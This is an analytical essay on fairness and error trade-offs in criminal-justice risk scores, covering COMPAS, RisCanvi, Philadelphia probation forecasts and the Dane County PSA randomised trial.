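"Low risk" here means the court would release the person under the single threshold. If the court detains 300 of every 1,000 defendants, equal false positive rates would mean detaining about 42 lower-risk people in place of 42 higher-risk ones. The crime figures are relative, so for every 100 violent crimes committed by people released under the single threshold, people released under equal false positive rates would commit about 107.

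The single threshold has a drawback too, since it detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among those who had no violent arrest in the two years, it detained 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants. Equalising those rates while keeping the number of detentions fixed means jailing some white defendants whom the court would otherwise release. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* identifies other cases in which constraints meant to increase fairness make some subgroups significantly worse off.

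The estimates are rough. Each test sample had only about 1,000 people, and the published figures have no margins of error. The study also predates Barenstein's correction, and its rule for selecting defendants seems to share the flaw Barenstein found, which would inflate the rate of reoffending. More importantly, most pretrial detention is much shorter than two years, so it could prevent only some of the crimes the study counts. The relative increase might still be about 7%, but the number of extra crimes during the pretrial period would be smaller than the two-year count.

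American courts also have a legal reason to prefer a single threshold. With race-specific thresholds, a court might release a Black defendant and detain an equally risky white one. Corbett-Davies and colleagues expect judges to subject such a rule to strict scrutiny, the most demanding test under the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection.

A single threshold does not guarantee fair treatment, however. A malicious developer could discriminate with a calibrated score, like the bank that scores applicants only by neighbourhood. The developer could ignore white defendants' criminal records and rate all of them as average. If the threshold were above that average, the court would detain only Black defendants. Corbett-Davies and colleagues found no evidence that any developer had done this deliberately, but carelessness can have the same effect, so they recommend inspecting the algorithm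 as well as its decisions.

### When arrests misstate crime

All of these figures measure crime by arrests. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) argue in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* that arrests are the wrong measure. They accept that COMPAS is unbiased as a measure of rearrest, but say that police arrest Black people too readily, so the score is biased as a measure of reoffending. A fairness constraint that makes a model worse at predicting arrests might then make it no worse, or even better, at predicting crimes.

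Label bias matters because a single threshold for arrest risk can hold two groups to different standards. Suppose that police arrest 60% of offenders in one group and 40% in another. A 24% chance of arrest then corresponds to a 40% chance of offending in the first group and a 60% chance in the second. A court that detains people above a 24% risk of arrest therefore applies a higher threshold for offending to the second group. To apply the same threshold for offending to both groups, it would need a different threshold for arrest risk in each.

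Label bias does not affect the 2017 proof, which concerns true risk, but it can overturn the estimates. Suppose the risks in the example of Groups A and B came from arrest records. Releasing people from Group A with a 40% recorded risk and detaining people from Group B with a 10% recorded risk would add no crime if police were four times as likely to arrest an offender from Group A as one from Group B. If police were twice as likely, the exchange would still add crime, but less than the records suggest. The people exchanged in Broward would probably have risks closer together, so a smaller bias could eliminate the added crime.

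The size of the bias depends on the offence. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite figures in which Black people make up 29% of drug arrests but 12.5% of illegal drug users, which implies nearly three times as many drug arrests per user among Black people as among everyone else. A model that predicts any new arrest would absorb much of this bias. But Corbett-Davies and colleagues predicted arrests for violent crime, and cite research in which the racial make-up of people arrested for such crime matched victims' reports and offenders' own accounts.

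Cofone and Khern-am-nuai dispute this, citing research that does not find more violent offending by Black people after controlling for factors such as socioeconomic conditions and neighbourhood crime. This evidence doesn't settle the question, because two groups could offend equally often in the same circumstances and still have different overall rates if more members of one group live in circumstances where offending is more common. The overall rates determine whether a single threshold produces a gap. If violent arrests are roughly accurate, the 2017 estimates are still a rough guide, whatever the reasons for the difference in risk.

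Even where arrests are badly biased, equalising false positive rates is a poor way to correct for the bias. The right correction depends on how much more often police arrest one group for the same conduct, but the adjustment that equalises false positive rates depends on how risk is distributed in each group. That adjustment would usually be needed even if police arrested every offender and nobody else. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai concede that a constraint could correct too much or too little. Their claim that it sacrifices nothing holds only if the adjustment is no larger than the bias, and they have no direct measure of the bias in Broward.

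### Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's experiments

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also report new experiments on COMPAS, which support their argument less well than they suggest. They started with 60,789 COMPAS scores, apparently from about 20,000 assessments with three scores each, for missing court, reoffending and violence. They compared Black people with everyone else in three ways:

- **Weighting** gives some people more influence on the averages, so that the two groups have similar ages and other characteristics.
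- **Matching** compares each person with similar people in the other group and drops those without a good match.
- **A causal forest** repeatedly splits the data into small sets of similar people and compares the groups within each set.

The estimates ranged from 12% to 19%. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai interpret them as how much race raises a Black person's score, after controlling for factors including criminal history and socioeconomic status.

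The appendix does not support that reading. These methods cannot adjust for characteristics missing from the data, and the list of variables does not include income or the number of prior arrests or convictions. It includes sex, year of birth, language, marital status, the agency involved, and each person's legal and custody status. Black defendants in Broward were more likely to have prior arrests, so much of the estimated effect of race could be an effect of criminal history. Rudin and colleagues, who adjusted for criminal history, found at most a weak dependence on race. The list also includes a recommended supervision level, which probably depends on the COMPAS score. Controlling for a consequence of the score can distort the results in either direction.

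Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's other main finding is that ordinary models amplify bias. In the original data, people of other races had high scores 0.48 times as often as Black people. They then trained a logistic regression, a standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, and in its predictions the ratio fell to 0.37. This means Black people went from about 2.1 times as likely as others to be rated high risk to about 2.7 times as likely. They attribute the increase to the model being trained to predict biased arrest data as accurately as possible.

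But according to the appendix, the model was predicting whether a person had a COMPAS score of 5 or more. These data did not record who reoffended, so the experiment compares COMPAS with an imitation of COMPAS. An imitation that gives only yes-or-no answers can easily widen a gap between groups. If 60% of one group and 30% of another have high scores, and a model knows only which group a person belongs to, its most accurate guess is that everyone in the first group has a high score and nobody in the second does. This is a real danger of turning probabilities into labels, but the experiment doesn't measure what happens when a developer trains a model on arrests.

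Cofone and Khern-am-nuai tested fairness constraints on a separate file that did record reoffending. They searched for a model that rated the same share of Black people as of others as high risk. Their tables count a low-risk prediction as the "positive", so the figures below reverse their labels.

| | Black, standard model | Black, constrained model | Others, standard model | Others, constrained model |
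|---|---|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 218 of 621 | 14 of 621 | 82 of 623 | 9 of 623 |
| False positives | 63 | 2 | 27 | 1 |
| False negatives | 107 | 250 | 124 | 171 |

The constrained model nearly equalized error rates by flagging almost nobody, and it missed 421 of the 441 people who reoffended. This result cannot refute the 2017 estimates, because they kept detentions at 30%. A court that wanted to detain almost no one could do so with one very high threshold and no fairness constraint.

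Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also tried to equalise both error rates. Their model flagged 219 people, compared with 431 for the standard version. It produced 102 fewer false positives and 110 more false negatives, so its accuracy hardly changed. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful a false negative is relative to a false positive. The error rates were still far from equal, with false positive rates of about 8% for Black people and 3% for others, and false negative rates of about 51% and 72%.

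### Allowing a small gap

A legislature could ask for nearly rather than exactly equal error rates. In *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025) suggest that developers minimise a weighted sum of the false negative and false positive rates, α × FNR + β × FPR, averaged over groups in proportion to their size. Developers would also keep the difference between any two groups' false negative rates below a tolerance τ, such as 5 percentage points. They would then have to state openly how bad each type of error is and how much inequality is acceptable.

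The weights need to be chosen carefully because they apply to error rates rather than numbers of people. If 200 of 1,000 defendants would reoffend, one percentage point on the false negative rate is two people, while one point on the false positive rate is eight. Setting α equal to β would therefore treat each missed offender as four times as bad as each false positive. Wu and colleagues also leave the false positive term out of the final version of their formula. If that version is taken literally, a developer could satisfy it by flagging everyone, since there would be no false negatives and no gap. The version with both terms avoids this problem. Wu and colleagues did not test either version on data.

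In the example of Groups A and B, allowing a gap of 5 points in false positive rates, instead of requiring equal rates, would reduce the exchange from 120 people to 90 and the extra crimes from 36 to 27. But Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that the best rule under such a tolerance still uses thresholds, which will differ by race unless a single threshold already keeps the gap small enough. In Broward, the gap under a single threshold was 18 points. Wu and colleagues accept that adjustments of this kind could face a legal challenge as affirmative action.

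### Choosing among equally good models

Developers may be able to narrow a gap without separate thresholds by searching among equally accurate, or nearly equally accurate, models for one with smaller differences between groups. Researchers have proposed similar searches in lending. Many different models can predict an outcome about equally well, which is called model multiplicity, and Cofone and Khern-am-nuai use this as another argument that fairness need not reduce accuracy.

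Multiplicity also makes some decisions arbitrary, since one model may rate a person high risk while another, equally accurate model rates the same person low risk. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) studies both issues in Catalonia, where prisons have used a risk score called RisCanvi since 2009. The score informs decisions about parole, prison conditions and rehabilitation.

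RisCanvi predicts whether someone will commit a crime within five years of release and go back to prison for it, not whether they will be arrested. This reduces the problem of arrests that never lead to a conviction, although policing can still affect who ends up in court. With help from researchers at the Catalan justice department, Singh and Castillo turned the legal definition into an algorithm and applied it to about 17,500 releases.

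They then built simple points-based models and searched for those with the smallest differences in error rates between groups defined by age, sex and nationality. They allowed at most one percentage point more error on the training data than their best model. This produced 78 models, which they tested on 1,881 people released in 2019. All 78 agreed on nearly 70% of these people, and any two models agreed on 91% on average. Most disagreements were about people close to the threshold.

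For these people, Singh and Castillo propose using the lowest score from any of the models, so that a prisoner counts as high risk only if every model rates them as high risk. They base this on the legal principle of resolving doubt in the defendant's favour. Prisoners rarely have the information to challenge a score, and under this policy they get the benefit of a successful challenge without having to make one.

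| | One points-based model | Lowest-risk policy |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 43% | 28% |
| False negative rate | 17% | 31% |
| Largest gap between groups in false positive rates | 2.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Accuracy | 65% | 71% |

In the test year, 29% of people returned to prison. At that rate, the policy would produce about 108 fewer false positives and 41 more false negatives per 1,000 releases. This is worthwhile only if a false negative is less than about 2.6 times as bad as a false positive. Singh and Castillo acknowledge the harm to public safety, although the policy missed far fewer of the people who returned than the current version of RisCanvi, which missed 84% of them.

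The policy works much like a higher threshold. Singh and Castillo compared it with combining the models, choosing one at random for each person, and using the highest score. Of these options, it had the best balanced accuracy, which is the average of two shares: the share of people who returned that it classified correctly, and the same share for people who did not return. These comparisons don't show whether one model with a higher threshold would do as well. The policy's results also depend on how many models the developer finds, because adding a model can lower a person's score but never raise it.

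In Catalonia, 37% of Spanish nationals and 42% of foreigners returned to prison over the whole period. That difference is narrower than the one between Black and white defendants in Broward, so Catalonia's small gaps in error rates don't show that Broward could achieve similar ones with little sacrifice. Chouldechova's identity also implies that when base rates differ, equal error rates would make the share of flagged defendants who reoffend differ between the two groups.

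### Idaho's bill

The 2019 Idaho bill that would have required equal error rates began as a broader ban on bias. Its sponsor, Representative Greg Chaney, explains in Law360's *The Criminal Justice System's Algorithms Need Transparency* that courts could not have used a pretrial algorithm until it was shown to be free of bias against protected classes.

According to MuckRock's *Idaho legislators approve law requiring transparency for risk assessment tools*, opponents asked whether such a strict rule would block reforms that use risk scores to reduce jail populations. Chaney replied that he would rather give up the tools than use biased ones.

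That version failed, but an amended one became law. Idaho Legislature's *House Amendment to H.B. No. 118* (2019), which Chaney himself moved, replaced the original text with transparency rules. LegiScan's *ID H0118* (2019) records that the Senate passed the amended bill 33–0 and the House 60–0, and that the governor signed it on 28 March. According to EPIC's *Idaho Enacts Law Requiring Transparency in Pre-Trial Risk Assessments* (2019), the law makes public the data and documents behind a pretrial score, lets defendants review the calculations behind their own scores, and stops developers from using trade secrecy as a defence.

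## Philadelphia probation: setting the cost of each error in advance

Wu and colleagues want developers to say openly how bad each kind of error is. Philadelphia's Adult Probation and Parole Department had already tried this in a series of forecasts built with researchers at the University of Pennsylvania. The department had about 50,000 people under supervision, and a typical officer supervised 150 to 200 of them. Most people reported once a month for 10 to 15 minutes, whatever their record. Officials wanted to spend more time on the few who were likely to commit serious violence and less on everyone else. The forecasts affected how closely officers supervised people, not whether they went to jail.

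### Ten false positives for each missed murderer

In *Forecasting murder within a population of probationers and parolees*, Berk, Sherman and colleagues (2009) tried to identify people who would be charged with murder or attempted murder within two years of starting supervision. Only about one in 100 were, so a model could be 99% accurate by predicting that nobody would be charged. Logistic regression did almost exactly that, flagging only two of 30,000 people, one of them a false positive.

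The researchers therefore asked officials how bad each kind of error would be. Officials thought it would be very bad to miss a future murderer. False positives worried them much less, because the main result would be extra supervision and services, which the person might need anyway. When pressed for a number, the officials agreed that a false negative was about 10 times as bad as a false positive.

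The researchers then built a random forest, a model made of hundreds of decision trees. Each tree sorts people with a series of questions, such as whether they are under 23 or have a past gun conviction, until it reaches groups with similar outcomes. Each tree is trained on a different random sample of past cases, and each of its questions is chosen from a few randomly selected inputs. The trees then vote on each person. To build in the cost ratio, the researchers changed the mix of murder and non-murder cases in the samples, because a tree trained on more murder cases predicts murder more readily. They adjusted the mix by trial and error until the forest made about ten false positives for each false negative.

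| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Charged with murder or attempted murder | 137 | 185 |
| Not charged | 1,764 | 27,914 |

The final ratio was 9.5 to 1. About 7% of flagged people faced a charge, compared with 1% of everyone under supervision.

But a ratio of errors is not a ratio of costs. If a missed murderer is 10 times as bad as a false positive, the department should accept at most ten false positives for each murderer it catches. The forest produced almost 13. Weighted by the officials' own values, its errors total 1,764 + 10 × 185 = 3,614 units, compared with 10 × 322 = 3,220 for flagging nobody. The threshold formula also shows that the forest flagged too many people. A 10 to 1 ratio means flagging only people whose risk is above 1/11, or 9%, and the flagged group averaged 7%. The officials could reply that a false positive did so little harm that the true ratio was higher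 than 10, but then the number they gave did not express their view.

### From 10 to 1 to 2.6 to 1

In March 2009 the department began to score every new case with a broader forecast. Barnes and Hyatt (2012), in *Classifying Adult Probationers by Forecasting Future Offending*, describe three successive versions, all of which predict what a person will do within two years:

- **High risk:** at least one serious offence, meaning murder, attempted murder, aggravated assault, robbery or a sexual crime.
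- **Moderate risk:** only less serious offences.
- **Low risk:** no new offence.

Officials started with a cost ratio of 10 to 1 here too, but the resulting model labelled far more people high risk than the department could supervise. Managers had calculated that they could treat about 15% of cases as high risk. After several rounds of rebuilding, the third version, installed in November 2011, used a ratio of about 2.6 to 1. A ratio of 10 to 1 sets the threshold at a 9% chance of a serious offence, and 2.6 to 1 sets it at 28%, so a person with a 15% chance would be above the first threshold but well below the second. The number of available officers therefore influenced the ratio at least as much as anybody's view of the harm.

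Barnes and Hyatt say that the department considered each false negative about 2.6 times as costly as a false positive. They calculated this figure by dividing the 11,700 false positives in the finished table by its 4,468 false negatives. On 15,088 cases from 2001 that they had not used to build the model, the same version had a ratio of 2.0, although the department's view of the costs had not changed.

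The 2001 cases also show what happened to one group of people as the department became more cautious. The counts for versions A and B are approximate.

| | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives per false negative | 1.5 | 1.75 | 2.0 |
| Cases labelled high risk | 1,811 | 2,037 | 2,253 |
| Serious offenders caught | 404 | 437 | 472 |
| False positives | 1,407 | 1,600 | 1,781 |
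| Serious offenders missed | 946 | 913 | 878 |

Version C caught 68 more serious offenders than version A but wrongly labelled 374 more people as high-risk, or about 5.5 for each extra offender. The versions also had different inputs and training data, so their different cost ratios may not explain the whole change. Overall, version C had 3.8 false positives for each serious offender it caught, so its high-risk label was worth using only if missing a serious offender was at least 3.8 times as bad as wrongly labelling somebody. That is more than the 2.6 the department supposedly accepted.

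The model had looked much better on the data used to build it, where 38% of the high-risk group committed a serious offence, compared with 21% in the 2001 cases. Barnes and Hyatt suggest that differences between the samples may explain the drop in accuracy. Another likely reason is that the 119,988 cases used to build version C came from only 71,976 people. Each tree was tested on cases it had not learned from, but it may have learned from other cases involving the same person.

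Barnes and Hyatt also argue that many false positives were premature rather than wrong, because nearly 45% of the high-risk group had committed a serious offence within eight years. The figure for the low-risk group was 14%, which is some evidence that the model identified real differences. But an offence seven years later does little to justify close supervision now.

### Did the supervision work?

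The department created a separate division for each risk level and told staff to follow the forecasts even when they disagreed with them. There were some exceptions. For example, officers moved low-risk people with any history of sexual offending to moderate supervision.

To test lighter supervision, the department randomly assigned some low-risk people to it and kept others under the usual regime. Barnes and Hyatt report that lighter supervision did not increase offending. The old monthly meetings had apparently burdened low-risk people while preventing little or no crime. Using the forecasts, the department handled 28% more cases with 15% fewer staff.

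The case for the high-risk label depends on whether close supervision prevents crime, and a trial of this was still running in 2012. Hyatt and Barnes reported the results in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Impact of Intensive Supervision on the Recidivism of High-Risk Probationers* (2017). Intensive supervision did not reduce new offences, but more of the people who received it broke the rules of probation and went to jail. On that evidence, no cost ratio could justify intensive supervision as a way to prevent crime.

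### Race and postcode

The murder forecast used race as an input. Berk and colleagues found that leaving it out increased forecasting error by 2%, and they thought the public might reasonably accept the extra error to make the forecasts more legitimate. They also argued that staff who judge risk without a model may be just as biased, but that nobody measures their bias.

The later forecasts did not use race. Version C had 12 inputs, including age, age at first charge, numbers of past charges, time since the last serious offence, and time in the county's jails. It counted charges even if they had not led to a conviction. Three inputs, including past sexual offences, added little accuracy, but officials thought these were needed to defend the model to others in the justice system.

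Postcode was more controversial. Earlier versions used census data about each area, such as average income, while version C used the postcode itself. Version C labelled more than a quarter of cases from one part of West Philadelphia high risk. Two people with the same age and record could therefore get different supervision because of where they lived, and postcode can be a proxy for race. But postcode was also among the more useful inputs. Barnes and Hyatt ask whether such inputs might be acceptable for deciding on supervision or treatment but not for sentencing.

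*Almost Politically Acceptable Criminal Justice Risk Assessment* (Berk and Elzarka, 2019) reports that officials eventually removed postcode because they worried about even the appearance of unfairness. It adds that the people who benefited from lighter supervision were disproportionately Black.

Durham Constabulary, a police force in north-east England, built a similar model called the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART). *Algorithmic Risk Assessment Policing Models* (2018), which Barnes co-wrote with Oswald, Grace and colleagues, describes it. HART used a random forest to sort people in police custody into the same three risk levels, and its developers made it more likely to overestimate risk than to underestimate it. Officers used the forecasts to help decide who could join a rehabilitation programme instead of facing prosecution. Critics objected that HART's use of postcodes could penalise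 people from poor areas. The force stopped using HART in 2020, citing the work needed to keep it up to date and oversee it properly.

### Training a model on white defendants only

Berk and Elzarka propose another response to concerns about race, which is to train a model only on white defendants and use it to score everyone. They reason that if the justice system favours white people, this extends the advantage to Black defendants without making any white defendant worse off. Since no score can satisfy every definition of fairness, they look for one that enough of the people involved would accept.

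They tested the idea on 300,000 people arraigned (brought to a first hearing after arrest) in a large American metropolitan area. The model predicted whether, after release, a person would be arrested for a violent crime, arrested for another crime, or not arrested. Its inputs excluded race, sex, juvenile arrests and past arrests for minor offences, over which police have more discretion. Officials had provisionally decided to treat every kind of error as equally bad.

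| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Actual arrests for violence | 7% | 11% |
| Predicted, model trained on everyone | 12.1% | 12.0% |
| Predicted, model trained on white defendants | 9.5% | 15.7% |
| Predicted, white-trained model with less weight on violent arrests | 2.6% | 5.1% |

Training on white defendants produced a gap that the ordinary model did not have. Berk and Elzarka warn that small changes in a model's settings can move these figures by several percentage points, but the result doesn't suggest that their method helps Black defendants. They argue that any remaining unfairness must come from the data, because the algorithm treats everyone as if they were white. But developers choose whose records to use for training, and that choice can disadvantage a group.

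The method assumes that a criminal record means the same thing for Black and white defendants. If police arrest Black people more readily, five past arrests indicate less crime for a Black defendant than for a white one. A model trained on white defendants will then overestimate the Black defendant's risk. Hellman suggested almost the opposite approach, telling the model a defendant's race so that it could weigh the same fact differently.

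Berk and Elzarka tried to correct for inflated records by replacing Black defendants' counts of past arrests with their square roots. This increased the share predicted to be arrested for violence to 21%, probably because the model was trained on the original counts. They had more success when they gave violent arrests less weight in training, which in effect treated missing one as a less serious error. The gap between the shares of Black and white defendants predicted to be arrested for violence fell from about 6 percentage points to 2.5. In relative terms the gap widened, since Black defendants went from 1.6 times to twice as likely as white defendants to get this prediction. The model also missed over 90% of the people in each group who were later arrested for violence. Berk and Elzarka think this version may be more politically acceptable, but much of the improvement comes from predicting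 violence for very few people.

### Who bears the cost of a false positive?

Philadelphia's officials considered errors mainly from the department's point of view. Barnes and Hyatt describe a false positive as an unnecessary use of the agency's resources, and they want its leaders to set the ratio because those leaders will have to live with the errors. But so will the people wrongly labelled high risk. Close supervision takes up their time and gives officers more chances to notice a missed appointment, which can lead to prison. A ratio that omits these harms treats false positives as less serious than they are.

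One reply is that every prediction method involves a cost ratio, whether or not anybody states it. Logistic regression missed nearly every future murderer because it weighted all errors equally, and an officer who relies on instinct also implicitly weighs one kind of error against the other. When officials state the ratio, other people can at least challenge it. This is a good reason to publish the ratio, but it doesn't justify leaving out the harm to the people labelled.

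The omission matters far more if a court uses the forecast to jail people. According to Berk and colleagues, Philadelphia judges asked for the murder forecasts to help with bail decisions. Officials had chosen the 10 to 1 ratio because they assumed a false positive would mainly mean extra services, so the ratio was unsuitable for decisions about jail.

Dobbie, Goldin and Yang measured some of the harms of jail in *The Effects of Pretrial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment* (2018). Judges tend to detain people they consider riskier, so simply comparing detained and released defendants would be misleading. The study instead used differences in strictness among bail judges in Philadelphia and Miami, who are assigned to defendants largely by chance. Its estimates therefore apply to defendants whom a strict judge would detain and a lenient one would release.

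For these defendants, release within three days reduced the chance of conviction by about 14 percentage points, mainly because fewer of them pleaded guilty. It also made them about 9 points more likely to have a formal job three to four years later. Released defendants missed court more often and had more arrests before their cases ended, but fewer afterwards. Detention therefore had no clear overall effect on crime. A later study, *The Economic Costs of Pretrial Detention* (2021), estimates that detention costs a person almost $30,000 over time.

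### A threshold based on people's own choices

In Stevenson and Mayson's survey, respondents compared harms with each other rather than with sums of money. A sum of money is hard to compare with the harm of an assault, and a dollar matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. One question was whether people would rather spend a month in jail or be the victim of a burglary. Respondents had to imagine themselves in both positions, much as the philosopher John Rawls imagined people choosing principles of justice without knowing their own place in society. The typical answers were similar across race, sex and class, and among people with experience of jail or crime.

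The median answers were a day in jail for a burglary, three days for a robbery and a month for an aggravated assault. By these answers, a detention would be justified only if the chance that the person would commit the crime during that time were at least the length of the detention divided by the median answer for that crime.

| Length of detention | To prevent a burglary | To prevent a robbery | To prevent an aggravated assault |
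|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 100% | 33% | 3% |
| 3 days | Never justified | 100% | 10% |
| 2 weeks | Never justified | Never justified | 47% |
| 1 month | Never justified | Never justified | 100% |

Stevenson and Mayson round the two-week figure to 50% in *Virtually No One is Dangerous Enough to Justify Jail*, published in The Appeal. At that risk, a court would prevent one serious assault for every two people it jailed for two weeks, or one per month of detention.

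The survey also allows a rough check on the department's first cost ratio. If a court adopted a ratio of 10 to 1 for aggravated assaults, its threshold would be 9%, and the median answers would justify a detention of less than three days. The survey did not cover murder or probation, so it cannot show what ratio Philadelphia should have used, but researchers could similarly ask people to compare a crime with two years of close supervision.

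Stevenson and Mayson suspect that courts already give a defendant's suffering less weight than a victim's, perhaps because courts regard defendants as guilty or because defendants are disproportionately Black, brown and poor. They reject this unequal weighting in general, but concede that equal weight can seem unjust when there is credible evidence that the defendant threatened a particular person.

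Respondents' answers also varied widely around the median. Carter, a blogger who reproduces the survey's percentiles, reports that a quarter of respondents considered an assault as bad as five days in jail or less, and another quarter considered it as bad as six months or more. At six months, the threshold for a month's detention falls from 100% to 17%, still about seven times the 2.5% monthly rate of violent arrests in COMPAS's highest risk group. The threshold falls below that rate, to about 2.4%, only at the 90th percentile, where an assault is considered as bad as three and a half years in jail. So even if every violent arrest were for an aggravated assault, only about one respondent in ten gave an answer that would justify jailing that group for a month.

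## Dane County bail hearings: a randomised trial

A threshold matters only if officials act on it. American judges can usually ignore a risk score, so even an accurate one may change little. Dane County, Wisconsin, which includes Madison, tested whether a score changed decisions at its bail hearings from 2017 to 2019. In about half of the cases, effectively chosen at random, the official in charge received a report from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). Imai, Jiang and colleagues, who describe the trial in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), believe it was the first real-world randomised trial of how a risk score affects judges' decisions.

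### Nine facts and three scores

The PSA uses a defendant's age and eight facts about the current charge, pending charges and criminal record. It leaves out race and sex. *A Risk Assessment of a Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool* (Faddoul, Ruhrmann and Lee, 2020) quotes the PSA funder's aim of not relying on "factors such as race, ethnicity or geography". According to *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020), the funder and developers also wanted to avoid interviews, which are expensive and can raise legal problems. The PSA therefore has no equivalent of COMPAS's questions about work and friends.

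A computer program adds up points for each of three outcomes. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues set out the weights in *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021).

| Fact | Missed court | New crime | Violent crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge pending at time of arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Past conviction for a misdemeanour or a felony | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Past convictions for both | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| One or two past violent convictions | – | 1 | 1 |
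| Three or more past violent convictions | – | 2 | 2 |
| Past sentence to jail or prison | – | 2 | – |
| One missed court date in the past two years | 2 | 1 | – |
| Two or more missed court dates in the past two years | 4 | 2 | – |
| Missed court date more than two years ago | 1 | – | – |
| Current charge is violent | – | – | 2, or 3 if aged 20 or under |
| Aged 22 or under | – | 2 | – |

The program converts the first two totals into scores from 1 to 6. For missed court, 5 or 6 points give a score of 5, and 7 points give a score of 6. For new crime, 7 or 8 points give a score of 5, and 9 or more give a score of 6. A total of 4 or more in the last column triggers a warning flag for violent crime.

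### The table that sets the threshold

The scores work the same way everywhere, but each jurisdiction has its own Decision Making Framework, a table that turns them into a recommendation. In Dane County the main choice was between a signature bond and cash bail. A defendant with a signature bond owes money only after breaking the conditions of release, while a defendant with cash bail must deposit the money before release. The framework recommended cash bail if either six-point score was 5 or more, the violence flag was present, the current charge was one of several serious violent offences, or another jurisdiction had extradited the defendant.

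This table, not the scores, reflects how the county weighs missed court dates against needless bail. Lowering the cut-off from 5 to 4 would mean recommending cash bail for more people without changing anyone's score. It would imply that the county was more concerned about missed court dates, or less concerned about needless bail. Philadelphia's officials stated a cost ratio, but the table doesn't include one. A score of 5 isn't a probability, so working out the implied ratio would require measuring how often people with that score miss court in Dane County.

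*Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* searched for changes to the violence flag that would be very unlikely to make outcomes worse. The result depended on the assumed cost of a violent crime. With a low cost, the method removed the flag from some defendants, and with a high cost it kept the existing rule. For the choice between signature bonds and cash bail, the data were too noisy to support any change.

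Jason Hanson, the court commissioner who conducted most of the hearings, distrusted the framework. He told Greiner and colleagues that he looked mainly at the two six-point scores, recent missed court dates and pending cases. He suspected that the recommendations came from a debate about community standards that officials had too little time to prepare for. Community standards are a proper basis for a threshold, but a rushed debate about them is a good reason to doubt the result.

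The framework also fitted Wisconsin law poorly. At the time, the law limited cash bail to the amount needed to make the defendant return to court, but the framework recommended cash bail for people with a high score for new crime even if they were likely to return.

### Why age but not race or sex?

Age alone can change the recommendation. Suppose a defendant faces a non-violent charge and has another charge pending, one misdemeanour conviction and one recent missed court date. At 23, this person has 5 points for new crime and 4 for missed court. Both totals give a score of 4, so the framework recommends a signature bond. At 22, the same person has 7 points for new crime, which give a score of 5, so the framework recommends cash bail.

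Age and sex both predict rearrest well, so accuracy alone cannot explain why the PSA uses age but not sex. A better reason is that everyone is young at first, so a rule that counts against the young affects each person for only part of their life, while a rule that counts against men or Black people affects the same people permanently. American courts make a similar distinction in constitutional law, applying strict scrutiny to classifications by race and a somewhat weaker test to classifications by sex, but usually upholding a classification by age if it has a rational basis.

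This argument is weaker for someone whose only arrest comes at 19, because they will never benefit from lenient treatment at 40. Young defendants also cannot change their age. Courts often treat youth as a reason for leniency at sentencing, whereas the PSA adds points for it. The two practices are consistent, since a young person may be both less to blame and more likely to reoffend, but the PSA measures only the risk. Age can also be a proxy for race. Black defendants in Broward County tended to be younger, so points for youth would probably be added to their scores more often.

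### How the trial worked

A clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived. In even-numbered cases, staff gave the commissioner, the prosecutor and the defence lawyer a printout of the scores, the facts behind them and the framework's recommendation. Nobody at the hearing received the printout in odd-numbered cases. Hearings usually lasted three to seven minutes. In every case the commissioner had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and the defence sometimes described the defendant's job, family and time in the area.

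Earlier researchers had mostly studied judges' use of scores through hypothetical cases or observational data, for example by comparing decisions before and after a court adopted a score. Researchers making that comparison in Dane County could easily have mistaken the effects of other reforms for those of the PSA. At the time, the county also reduced the average wait for a first hearing from more than 65 hours to about 48, cut back on drug testing and introduced text-message reminders of court dates.

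The best-known analyses use interim data on 1,891 people, covering each person's first hearing during the first year of the trial and what happened in the following year. In an updated version of the data, 18% missed court, 25% were arrested or cited for a new crime, and 5% for a new violent crime.

### Counting mistakes that nobody can see

A false positive in this trial is a person who got cash bail but would have caused no trouble on a signature bond. Researchers cannot count these people directly because the commissioner's decision determines which outcomes they can observe, a difficulty known as the selective labels problem.

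Randomisation makes it possible to measure how the printout changed the number of false positives, although not the number itself. Because the printout went to cases more or less at random, the cases with and without it should contain about the same share of people who would have behaved well on a signature bond. Each of these people was either given a signature bond and is a visible true negative, or given cash bail and is an invisible false positive. If the printout raises the share of true negatives by one percentage point, it must therefore lower the share of false positives by one point.

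In the first version of the data, 494 of 943 people (52.4%) got a signature bond and had no new arrest or citation when the judge had no printout, compared with 503 of 948 (53.1%) when the judge had one. False positives for new crime were therefore about 0.7 percentage points lower with the printout. False negatives, people who got a signature bond and then had a new arrest or citation, can be counted directly, and their share fell from 22.4% to 21.3%. Total mistakes fell by about 1.7 points, too small a change to distinguish from chance in a sample of this size.

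*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) applied a more refined version of this method to the updated data and found no significant change in mistakes, whether judged by missed court dates, new crime or violent crime.

The method assumes that the printout affects defendants only through the commissioner's decision. Ben-Michael and colleagues say the trial's design guarantees this, but Greiner and colleagues report that the commissioner usually mentioned the PSA when he announced a decision. Defendants could therefore learn that he had seen a score. Knowing this probably had little effect on whether they came back to court, but the trial does not rule out an effect.

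### What the commissioner did with the printout

| | Without the printout | With the printout |
|---|---|---|
| Framework and commissioner both chose a signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Only the framework chose cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Only the commissioner chose cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Both chose cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |

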